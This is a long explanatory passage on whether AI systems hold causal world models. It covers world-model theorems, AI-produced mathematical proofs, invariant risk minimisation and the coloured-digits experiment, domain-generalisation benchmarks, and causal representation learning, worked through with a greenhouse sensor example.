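- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, since an agent that should always do the same thing has nothing to learn.

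The result holds for "almost all" decision problems, excluding finely balanced ones, such as those where a variable changes the spread of the payoffs but not their average. An agent that always decides perfectly must have an exact causal model. If it falls slightly short of the best possible payoff, its model may contain errors proportional to the shortfall and omit weak causal links. According to the references in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), a later paper extends the result to decisions that do affect the environment.

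Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem about agents that pursue goals in several steps. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, which the agent can observe fully. The next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, the probabilities never change, every state is reachable from every other, and there are at least two actions. The agent can pursue any goal made of up to n steps, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

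√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof again works by giving the agent choices. For example, before pulling a lever 100 times, the agent chooses whether to aim for a light to come on at most 30 times or more than 30 times. Its choice indicates which outcome it treats as more likely, and varying the threshold of 30 narrows down the probability that a pull turns on the light. If that probability is 0.5 and the agent achieves 101-step goals half as often as the best possible agent, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that broke the assumption about success rates, and still recovered fairly accurate models.

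The bound is loose for rare events. If P is 0.001, the same agent's estimate can be wrong by 0.006, six times the probability, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is good only at goals it can reach with its next action, we can't learn anything useful about these probabilities from its choices.

Both theorems show that an agent with the required ability must have a world model, but they don't establish that predicting text, or anything else, produces such an agent. The shortest-route network lacked that ability, since a few detours were enough to make it fail, and its map was correspondingly poor. The theorems also show that the information in the world model can be recovered from the agent's choices, but not that the model is a separate part of the network that a researcher could find and inspect. These results support the view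 of pattern matching's critics that robust behaviour requires causal knowledge, but they also mean that any system that becomes robust enough has that knowledge, however it was trained.

### Proofs that were not in the training text

Most of the networks above are tiny by current standards. By late 2026, the largest AI systems had solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only match patterns.

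On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of new results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, unless P = NP, finding solutions even slightly better than the best standard approximations is infeasible in general for many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that the proof comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. He also quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career. Proofs in this area usually depend on writing possible solutions in a highly redundant code that a quick random test can check. Moshkovitz wrote that this proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She called the code "alien craziness", and it was neither of the two that specialists would have expected.

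In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released Lean-checked proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The result means that no formula-like procedure with a manageable number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a large matrix, a quantity closely related to the determinant. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the most important complexity result of the year so far.

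On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credited Anthropic's model Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

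These results refute one version of the charge. If pattern matching means reproducing or lightly rearranging the training text, a system limited to this could not have proved the Unique Games Conjecture, because the text contained neither the proof nor the code the proof depends on. A defender could widen the term to include patterns of reasoning abstract enough to produce new constructions, but then it is no longer clear what a system limited to pattern matching would be unable to do.

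These mathematical results are weaker evidence about what prediction alone teaches, because current reasoning models receive a great deal of further training after they learn to predict text, and the Riemann proof also had a human guide. Mathematics also differs from the critics' main examples. Everything relevant to a conjecture's truth is contained in its statement, whereas a doctor or an ecologist has to find out which hidden causes produced the data. A system could be excellent at proofs and still rely on the wrong correlations in a hospital's records.

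### What a checker adds

Proofs are a narrow basis for judging what AI will do in other areas. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology, but expect the pace of its effects on society to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. There is also a technical reason for caution, since a program can check a proof but not most open-ended answers.

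Suppose a model finds a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts. Its developer can use the proof checker Lean to reject the failures, publish only the success, and use the checker's results to train the next model. If the same model is right once in 1,000 attempts at describing an obscure person's career, nobody can filter out the other 999 without looking up the facts. The checker makes the output reliable by rejecting invalid proofs, but the model must still find a valid one occasionally, which a program that wrote random symbols would never do.

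OpenAI's own release gives some idea of what happens without one. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) notes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and corrected 14 others. The paper on the Unique Games Conjecture has a Lean version of its proof, but it had problems in the parts that Lean doesn't cover. Moshkovitz complained that it mentioned earlier work without explaining why it applied, and that its citations were often irrelevant.

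Researchers also disagree about whether the models reason at all. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts how researchers at Apple called this reasoning an "illusion of thinking" after the models' accuracy collapsed on surprisingly simple puzzles. Models then won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in a single attempt. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that science lacks adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, and proposes borrowing some from psychologists who study babies and animals. One of her examples is a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. An investigator had to vary the conditions to discover that it was responding to unconscious cues from its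 questioners.

The taxi detour and planetary force experiments keep the task nearly the same but remove whatever a shortcut would depend on. Researchers have yet to run equally clean tests on the largest models, partly because nobody has a complete account of the world that those models' training text describes. The dispute over reasoning may matter less for confabulation than it seems, because reasoning cannot recover an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, that a model never learned.

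## Learning rules that hold in every setting: the coloured digits experiment

Networks learned the structure of Othello and Manhattan better from random moves than from expert ones, because randomness breaks the correlations that shortcuts depend on. Developers can't randomise where cows appear in the world, but they often have data from several environments, such as different countries or hospitals. In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which uses the differences between environments to train a network to rely only on correlations that hold in all of them.

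### One classifier for every environment

IRM divides a network into two parts. The representation Φ turns an input into features, and the classifier w turns the features into a prediction. The average error in environment e is its risk, written R^e. Ordinary training minimises the total risk over all the training data. IRM does the same, but under a condition:

minimise Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,
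such that w minimises R^e(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄, in every training environment e

The symbol ∘ means applying Φ first and the classifier second. The network must find a representation for which the same classifier is best in every environment.

The earlier example of the two countries shows how this condition rules out relying on the grass. Suppose Φ keeps only the colour of the ground. The best classifier for the first country gives a green picture an 80% chance of showing a cow, and the best one for the second country gives it 90%. No single classifier is best in both, so this representation fails the condition. If Φ keeps only the animal's shape, the best classifier is right 82% of the time in both countries, and the condition is met. A representation that keeps nothing also meets the condition, because every classifier using it can only guess, but its total risk is high.

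A small numerical model connects this to causes. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y:

X₁ := noise with variance σ²
Y := X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1

The best linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 in an environment where σ² is 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 where it is 20. X₂, the effect of Y, is the better predictor in both, but its weight depends on the environment. When X₁ is used alone, its weight is 1 in every environment. More generally, Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor must use only Y's direct causes to be invariant under all interventions that leave the average of Y given its causes unchanged. This is why invariance is also one of the principles behind causal representation learning.

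### The penalty used in practice

The condition is expensive to check, because every candidate representation requires a separate search for the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simpler version, called IRMv1. Φ now produces the prediction score itself, and the classifier is just the number 1, by which the score is multiplied:

minimise Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R^e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ] over Φ

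The slope measures how much the error in environment e would change if all the scores became slightly larger or smaller. It is zero if 1 is the best multiplier for the scores in that environment. The penalty approximates the requirement that the same classifier be best in every environment. It uses a weaker requirement, that making all the predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the error in any environment. The number λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

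### Red and green digits

To test the method, Arjovsky and colleagues altered MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave digits from 0 to 4 one label and digits from 5 to 9 the other, then reversed the label on a random quarter of the images. A network that recognises every digit is therefore right 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each image red or green. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment.

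If the training environments are the same size, colour gives the right label for 85% of the pooled images. Colour and shape disagree on about 325 of every 1,000 images, and colour is right on about 213 of those, so the rule with the fewest errors uses colour alone. In the test environment, this rule is right only 10% of the time.

The penalty changes which rule training selects only if λ is large enough. Suppose a colour rule always gives its answer a probability of 85%, and a shape rule always gives its answer 75%. Error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label. Summed over both training environments, it is 0.85 for colour and 1.12 for shape, so ordinary training selects the colour rule. But the colour rule is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, and its squared slopes add up to 0.015. The shape rule has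 the right confidence in both, so its slopes are zero. With λ above about 19, the shape rule has the lower total of error and penalty.

Arjovsky and colleagues obtained these accuracies:

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |

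The first network's training accuracy was higher than the 85% possible from colour alone, so it must have memorised some of the images. IRM recovered most of the lost accuracy without colour being identified in advance as the problem. However, it did need each image to be labelled with its environment, and the data contained only one misleading feature.

### How many environments are enough

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed settings with a larger number of misleading features. In their model, each input mixes invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, with environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. They assume unlimited data from each environment.

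If the mixing is linear, IRM finds the best invariant rule only when there are more training environments than environmental features. Each new environment rules out some ways of combining the environmental features. With too few environments, some combination will have the same relation to the label in all of them. A network that uses this combination satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training error than the invariant rule, so IRM selects it. The coloured digits have one environmental feature and two training environments, which is just enough. Photographs that differ in nine respects, such as ground, light, season and camera, would need at least ten environments.

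The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a network that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to the training environments, and all the features everywhere else. Nearly all training inputs are close to those environments, so IRM's penalty is almost zero. In a test environment that is different enough, nearly all inputs fall outside that region, and the network makes the same predictions as one trained in the ordinary way. If the misleading correlations are reversed there, it is wrong almost every time. The proof shows that IRM's objective doesn't rule out such a network, but not that training would produce one.

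Another flaw of the simplified penalty is that a rule can satisfy it perfectly and still rely on colour, which the penalty was meant to remove, more than ordinary training does. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows this by reducing the coloured digits to two yes-or-no inputs, shape and colour. In one case, shape is right 90% of the time, while colour is right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training settings but only 10% in the test. The test loss is 0.18 for the true invariant rule, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for a rule that perfectly meets the penalty's weaker requirement about confidence. All three predict the same labels and differ only in how much colour changes their confidence.

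### What DomainBed found

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who developed IRM, then ran a much broader test. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared ordinary training with IRM and seven other special methods on seven collections of images. Their software, DomainBed, held out each environment in turn, tried 20 random choices of settings for every method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

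Ordinary training had an average accuracy of 67.0%, compared with 66.0% for IRM and 67.2% for the best method. On Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, the real data closest to the cow problem, IRM scored 47.9% and ordinary training 47.2%, but the difference was within the margin of error. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried two other ways of choosing the settings. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average under any of the three.

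Part of the reason is that they combined ordinary training with a strong network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. The copies had random crops and colour changes, and some were greyscale. A network can't rely on the exact shade of the grass if the shade keeps changing, so augmentation partly replaces IRM when a developer can guess which features are misleading.

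They didn't use augmentation on the coloured digits, because greyscale copies would have removed the colour that the network was supposed to learn to ignore. When they chose settings using held-out images from the training environments, IRM still had no advantage, scoring 51.8% against 52.0% for ordinary training, averaged over tests on each of the three environments. Such images favour settings that let the network use colour. When they chose settings using images from the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM can therefore work, but a developer would need labelled images from the new environment to know when it is working, and those images would usually be more useful as training data.

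The other collections also differ from the coloured digits in how their labels relate to the images. A photograph of a dog and a drawing of a dog look different, but people would give both the same label. Arjovsky and colleagues had expected ordinary training to do well on many such problems, because the relation between the whole image and its label is stable. They expected more benefit from their method where the label isn't a person's judgement of the image, as when a network predicts the result of a biopsy from an X-ray.

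Even on coloured digits, more data can make up for much of the difference. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that on a milder variant, with 500 training images, IRM was right on 72% of images under changed conditions and ordinary training on 69%, a gap about as large as the variation between runs. With 2,000 images, the figures were 91% and 90%. The paper's theory suggests that these methods work best when the misleading signal is simple and changes a lot between environments, as colour does, and less well on the subtle, complicated changes in most of DomainBed's collections.

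### Invariance and large pretrained models

Most developers now start from a model already trained on an enormous data set. CLIP, for example, was trained on 400 million captioned images from many more environments than any one developer could collect. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) describes the most serious objection to his own approach as the "scaling hypothesis", the idea that enough data would include every correlation in every environment, so a model would need no explicit principle of invariance. He replies that the world keeps producing new environments, but concedes that the evidence for IRM over ordinary training "was limited".

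Specialised methods can still improve on a pretrained model. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports average accuracies on five of DomainBed's collections. CLIP scored 70.3% without further training and 74.3% after ordinary training on the available environments. A method that merges models trained on those environments scored 4.7 points more. In a similar comparison in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026), CLIP scored 69.0% without further training and a specialised method scored 79.2%. More than half of that gain came from one of the five collections, where accuracy rose from 34.4% to 63.3%. The paper also found that existing methods did worse with types of network they weren't designed for.

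These gains don't show that the methods learned better rules from the differences between environments. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, sorted test images by how closely CLIP had matched each one to its correct label before any further training. After further training, accuracy was close to perfect on the best-matched images and close to zero on the worst. Recent methods did no better than older ones on the poorly matched images, but on the rest, some recent methods beat a model trained on the test environment. The methods seem to be good at preserving what CLIP has already learned, which is useful but different from discovering an invariant rule. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that naively applying older invariance methods to a model like CLIP can make it forget much of what it has learned.

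For the largest recent comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and other signals. They didn't include IRM, but one of their methods, JAT, directly enforces another kind of invariance by training the network to produce features that don't reveal which environment an input came from.

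| Task | Ordinary training | JAT | Best special method | Trained on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8% | 63.0% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons (video and sound) | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Faults in motors | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

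Dong and colleagues call the special methods' gains marginal, which seems too harsh for the motors, where the best method gained eight points. But no method was consistently best, and the one that led on kitchens came last on motors, below ordinary training. JAT's small gains may also reflect a weakness in its kind of invariance. If one country has more cows than another, features that identify cows also carry some information about the country, so a network trained to remove that information may lose part of the concept.

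Pretraining has not stopped models from relying on misleading correlations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large vision-language models on questions designed around such correlations, and the best scored 37.9%. Those models are more than a year old, and current ones may do better. None of the comparisons above tests an invariance method on the largest models of late 2026.

### Language models and confabulation

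Researchers have only recently begun to apply invariance to text. Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, note that earlier methods were mainly for classifying images or tables, and adapt the idea to training one language model on another's reasoning. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) builds on IRM to change what a trained model outputs on particular points. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) uses it only to interpret why training on examples of wrong reasoning can help a model with unfamiliar tasks, treating each type of reasoning error as an environment.

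Lopez-Paz makes the most direct connection to confabulation, arguing that a statement's probability is a poor guide to its truth because a falsehood repeated a million times in the training text becomes probable. In his view, truth is what stays the same across sources and perspectives. If one source repeatedly states that the capital of France is Berlin, a reader can reject the claim because newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias all contradict it.

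He suggests applying this when a language model answers a question, without retraining it. The model first lists perspectives that might change the answer. For a question about a patient's symptoms, these could be a rheumatologist's, a haematologist's and an endocrinologist's. It then answers from each perspective and extracts what the answers have in common. If they have nothing in common, it abstains. The final answer can draw on the reasoning as well as the conclusions, which together provide more information than the single label available to IRM.

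Lopez-Paz reports no experiment. The procedure would probably catch guesses such as Kalai's three different birthdays, but asking the question twice also catches many guesses, so a test would have to show that the procedure does better. Like semantic entropy, the procedure would miss a misconception the model repeats every time, and Lopez-Paz acknowledges that one model's perspectives are not independent sources. He proposes using other models, retrieved documents or experiments to expose such errors.

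No published work appears to measure whether IRM, or any similar training across environments, makes a model confabulate less. The closest evidence concerns small changes to a single image. In *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026) found that models more often describe things that aren't in a picture when slight alterations that preserve its meaning cause large changes in the representation. Their method makes the representation more stable, and they prove a limit on how much an alteration can then affect the model's false descriptions. The limit doesn't cover how many false descriptions the model gives, so a model that wrongly reported the same cow in every version of an image would still satisfy it.

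A warning sign of confabulation that holds in every setting may also be hard to find. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers to detect false answers from the activity of individual neurons in five language models. It trained one classifier for each of six subject areas and tested each on all six. In every model, the classifiers did worse on subjects they weren't trained on, which suggests that they, too, had learned correlations specific to one setting.

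## Recovering hidden causes from raw data

Invariant risk minimisation teaches a network which features to ignore. Causal representation learning has the larger aim of recovering the causes themselves. A camera pointed at a robotic arm records thousands of pixels, but a handful of joint angles determine most of what they show. A biologist measures thousands of genes in a cell, many of which rise and fall together because they take part in the same process. In both cases the learner receives observations

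x = g(z)

where z is the list of latent causes and g is the unknown function that turns them into measurements. The learner has to find z and also the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to each of its direct effects. Because both z and g are unknown, an error in one can hide an error in the other, and researchers in this field have spent much of their effort proving what the data can and can't determine.

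### What counts as recovering a cause

No method can recover z exactly. From pixels alone, a learner can't tell whether an angle should be in degrees or radians, or which joint should come first in the list. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the usual standard, which is that each recovered variable ẑ_j must depend on exactly one true cause:

ẑ_j = ψ_j(z_π(j))

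Here π reorders the causes, and each ψ_j is an invertible function of a single variable, such as the conversion from degrees to radians. The causes are identifiable if every solution that fits the data and the assumptions differs from the true causes only in these two ways. A weaker standard allows mixing within a group of variables but not between groups. A learner might then recover the position of a box without separating its horizontal and vertical coordinates.

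Finding the variables doesn't establish the causal relations between them, as the example of storks and births showed. Moran and Aragam distinguish generating realistic data from understanding what produced it. Two models with entirely different latent variables can generate exactly the same distribution of images. They then predict equally well, so a developer can't use predictive accuracy to pick the right one.

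### Two sensors in a greenhouse

Suppose a greenhouse has two cheap sensors that both respond to temperature (z₁) and humidity (z₂). We record each cause as a departure from its average, in units that make its variance 1, and assume for now that the two vary independently. The readings are

x₁ = 2z₁ + z₂
x₂ = z₁ + z₂

The coefficients form the mixing matrix A = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], written row by row. Its first column, (2, 1), gives the effect of temperature on the two sensors. Anybody who knew A could calculate the temperature as x₁ − x₂ and the humidity as 2x₂ − x₁. The learner has only the readings, whose variances and covariance form the matrix

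AAᵀ = [[5, 3], [3, 2]]

Now replace temperature and humidity with two invented variables, u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The invented variables are also uncorrelated with variance 1, and in terms of them the readings are

x₁ = (3u₁ − u₂)/√2
x₂ = √2 u₁

The covariance matrix is still [[5, 3], [3, 2]]. If temperature and humidity follow normal distributions, this matrix determines the whole distribution of the readings, so no amount of data could distinguish the real causes from the invented ones. Yet the two accounts differ in how the sensors work. With the real causes, both sensors respond to both variables, whereas with the invented ones the second sensor responds only to u₁. Every other angle of rotation gives another account that fits the data equally well.

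### The impossibility result

Moran and Aragam cite the general result that a learner can recover independent causes from a linear mixture, though not their order or scale, if none of the causes is normally distributed. Independent component analysis relies on this result. For example, two independent variables that are spread evenly over a range fill a square when plotted against each other, and a rotated square looks different from an upright one.

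This solution fails when the mixing is non-linear. Let z be any set of two or more independent latent variables with a probability density. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that infinitely many invertible functions f turn z into new variables with exactly the same distribution, although nearly everywhere each new variable depends on all of the old ones. One such function converts each variable to a normal distribution by matching percentiles, rotates the result as in the greenhouse example, and converts back. z and f(z) then fit the observations equally well, because the mixing function g can be changed to undo f.

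The theorem covers arbitrary data and arbitrary models. Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that a well-chosen model could exploit, but success then depends on assumptions about that structure, which a developer should state. They also trained more than 12,000 networks on seven collections of images, using six methods designed to separate latent variables without labels. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good networks without labels. Networks that separated the variables better did not need fewer examples to learn later tasks, though advocates of causal representations expect this to be one of the main benefits.

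### What an intervention adds

Suppose that somebody installs a heater in the greenhouse that switches on and off at random, raising the variance of the temperature from 1 to 4 and changing nothing else. The covariance matrix of the readings becomes [[17, 9], [9, 5]]. Subtracting the old matrix gives

[[12, 6], [6, 3]] = 3 × [[4, 2], [2, 1]]

The matrix on the right is the outer product of (2, 1) with itself, which is the table of pairwise products of its entries. The learner has therefore found the first column of A up to sign, since (−2, −1) would give the same table. Subtracting [[4, 2], [2, 1]] from the original covariance matrix leaves [[1, 1], [1, 1]], so the second column is (1, 1), again up to sign. The rotated accounts no longer fit, because under them the heater would have to change both invented variables at once.

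The problem is harder when one variable causes the other. Suppose warmth increases evaporation, so that humidity is z₂ := z₁ + n, where n is independent noise with variance 1. The readings are now x₁ = 3z₁ + n and x₂ = 2z₁ + n, and the heater reveals the column (3, 2), which combines temperature's direct effect on the sensors with its effect through humidity. A learner that still treated the causes as independent would recover the temperature correctly, but its second cause would be n, the part of the humidity that temperature doesn't explain.

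Making the humidity noisier wouldn't correct this mistake. It would reveal that the column for humidity is (1, 1), but not whether temperature affects humidity strongly, weakly or not at all, because a different direct effect of temperature on the sensors could always make up the difference. An experimenter has to change the relation between the two variables. There are two ways of doing so:

- A soft intervention alters the relation without removing it. A fan might make humidity less sensitive to temperature. In the linear greenhouse, this would show that temperature affects humidity, but not how strongly.
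- A hard intervention cuts the variable off from its causes. A humidifier might set the humidity at random, whatever the temperature. This also reveals the strength of the effect.

Biologists can often perform only soft interventions, because techniques such as RNA interference reduce a gene's activity without disconnecting it from the genes that regulate it.

### The score-based method, step by step

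Covariances are enough for the greenhouse, but most systems need a more general way to detect what an intervention changed. Varici and Acartürk (2023), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions*, proposed using the score, the gradient of the log of the probability density. For each variable, the score gives the rate at which the log-density changes as that variable increases and the others stay fixed.

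The score is useful because the density in a causal model is a product of factors, one for each variable given its direct causes. The log-density is therefore a sum, and an intervention on one variable replaces only one term. That term contains only the variable and its direct causes, so the scores of all other variables stay the same.

In the greenhouse with normal distributions, let the heater raise the variance of the temperature to 4, and let the humidifier give the humidity a variance of 1 regardless of temperature. Subtracting the scores during each experiment from the scores before it gives:

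| Experiment | Change in score of temperature | Change in score of humidity |
|---|---|---|
| Heater | −¾z₁ | 0 |
| Humidifier | z₂ − z₁ | z₁ |

The zero shows that humidity isn't a cause of temperature. The humidifier changes both scores because temperature is a cause of humidity.

The learner can't compute this table directly, since it doesn't have z₁ and z₂. It can estimate the scores of the sensor readings, though, and multiplying the change in those by Aᵀ gives the change in the latent scores. It can therefore search for columns of A that produce the right pattern of zeros. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, do this for linear mixing in three stages:

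1. **Find the order.** The learner leaves out one experiment at a time and looks for a column that cancels the score changes in all the others. The heater changes the scores of the two readings by equal and opposite amounts, so (1, 1) cancels them. No column cancels the changes that the humidifier causes. The variable behind the humidifier experiment must therefore come last, with no effects on other latent variables. In a larger system, the learner would set this experiment aside and repeat the search.
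2. **Find the ancestors.** For each earlier and later variable, the learner tests whether a column exists that would cancel the score changes if the earlier one had no influence on the later one. If none does, it draws an arrow. It now has a first estimate of the variables. Temperature comes out correctly as x₁ − x₂, but the estimate of humidity might be x₂, which equals z₁ + z₂ and so still contains its cause.
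3. **Remove the mixture.** Temperature and humidity are uncorrelated while the humidifier is running, but x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are not. The learner subtracts the multiple of the temperature that removes the correlation. This gives x₂ − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂ − x₁, which is the humidity. It then uses the corrected variables to redraw the arrows.

The learner doesn't need to know which variable each experiment targeted. Varici and colleagues prove that, with linear mixing, undisturbed data and one hard intervention on each variable are enough to recover everything except the variables' order and scale. With soft interventions, the learner can recover each variable only in combination with its ancestors (its causes, their causes and so on).

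A camera image is not a linear mixture of its causes. To handle a general mixing function g, Varici and colleagues use two different hard interventions on each variable. Both interventions cut the variable off from its causes, so the two sets of scores differ only for that variable. The learner then considers every encoder that turns observations into latent variables, paired with a decoder that recovers the observations without loss. It chooses the pair for which the fewest latent scores change between the two interventions. The proof requires g to be smooth and invertible, which rules out pictures where one object completely hides another.

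### Other sources of information

Researchers often cannot experiment on each latent variable, especially when they don't know what the variables are. They have therefore looked for substitutes for these experiments in other kinds of data or structure, and each substitute requires its own assumptions.

Data from many environments, such as different hospitals or countries, can serve as natural experiments in which unknown variables have changed. The function g must be the same in all of them, and the causal mechanisms must change in enough different ways. If two variables always change together, the learner can't separate them.

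In a video, causes come before their effects, which helps show which variables affect which. Several methods assume that variables don't affect one another within a single time step. This is reasonable for a fast camera but not for a monthly survey. Varici and colleagues list newer methods that allow such instantaneous effects if the data are diverse enough.

**Paired views.** The learner receives pairs of observations in which some causes stayed the same and others changed. Suppose one pair of greenhouse photographs shares its temperature and humidity, and another shares its temperature and light. Only temperature stayed the same within both pairs, so the learner can isolate it. Magliacane presents a result that requires the learner to know how many causes stayed the same, and every cause to have some chance of being the only one that stayed the same within both of two pairs. *Concept Modulation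 Models* (2026) describes a version that also recovers the causal graph, using observations from before and after an unknown intervention, with the same background noise in both.

A rotation usually makes every latent variable affect every measurement. A learner that assumes sparsity, meaning that each variable affects only a few measurements, can therefore rule out most rotations. Moran and Aragam describe one such assumption, in which each variable has at least two "anchor" measurements that depend on it alone. In the greenhouse, these would be two ordinary thermometers and two hygrometers among many sensors that mix temperature and humidity, though the learner wouldn't need to know which they were. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) uses a similar condition for causes that take a limited number of values, and argues that it is less demanding than it looks when there are many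 measurements.

These assumptions all concern the latent variables or how they produce the data, so a developer can rarely check them fully from the data. An experimenter who uses a heater at least knows that something has changed.

### What recent theory has relaxed

Much recent work tries to recover hidden causes without hard interventions on one variable at a time. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows soft interventions that affect several variables at once and have unknown targets. The mixing function g can be any smooth, invertible function. Earlier results for such environments either required linear mixing or recovered only which variables were linked, not the direction of every link.

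Their proof finds the directions from third derivatives of the log-density. If each variable is a curved function of its causes plus normally distributed noise, as in z₂ := f(z₁) + n, and n has variance 1, then the log-density's term for humidity (z₂) is −(z₂ − f(z₁))²/2. This is quadratic in z₂, so its second derivative with respect to z₂ is constant and its third derivatives involving z₂ twice are zero. The same isn't true of z₁, because f is curved. A variable with no effects has this pattern in every environment, so the learner can identify it, find its causes, remove it and continue with the rest.

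This recovery requires many environments. Under the conditions of the theorem, two causally linked variables need at least eight, and the environments must differ in sufficiently independent ways. Even then, the learner may recover a variable only mixed with its "surrounding parents", which are direct causes of the variable that also directly affect everything it affects. In the greenhouse, humidity has no further effects, so temperature automatically counts as a surrounding parent. The learner would know the arrow between them but could not separate humidity from temperature.

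The following table compares this guarantee with those of Varici and colleagues, who also use undisturbed data in each case:

| Function g | Interventions | Each variable recovered | Graph recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One hard per variable | Alone | Fully |
| Linear | One soft per variable | Mixed with its ancestors | Ancestry only |
| Linear, with sufficiently non-linear causal links | One soft per variable | Mixed with surrounding parents | Fully |
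| Any smooth, invertible function | Two hard per variable | Alone | Fully |
| Any smooth, invertible function, with non-linear links and normal noise | Soft, with several unknown targets | Mixed with surrounding parents | Fully |

The theorems describe what a learner could find with unlimited data. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025), which gives a guarantee up to surrounding parents for linear systems, acknowledges that much of the field's theory assumes unlimited data. With a limited sample, a learner has to estimate scores or derivatives, and third derivatives of a density are particularly hard to estimate.

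In *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026) produce a range of plausible causal structures with probabilities instead of a single answer. They applied their method to the World Values Survey, treating countries as environments. The results suggested that economic hardship and demographics influence cultural conservatism, which is plausible, but nobody knows the true causal graph. Researchers can measure accuracy directly only on simulated or specially built systems whose causes they know.

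### From causes to concepts

Even a learner that recovers the hidden variables perfectly returns them unnamed and in an arbitrary order, so someone still has to find out which one is, for example, temperature. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) does this with a small number of labelled examples, which are needed only to match each concept to a variable that the learner has already separated. Its linear method has a guarantee for finite samples.

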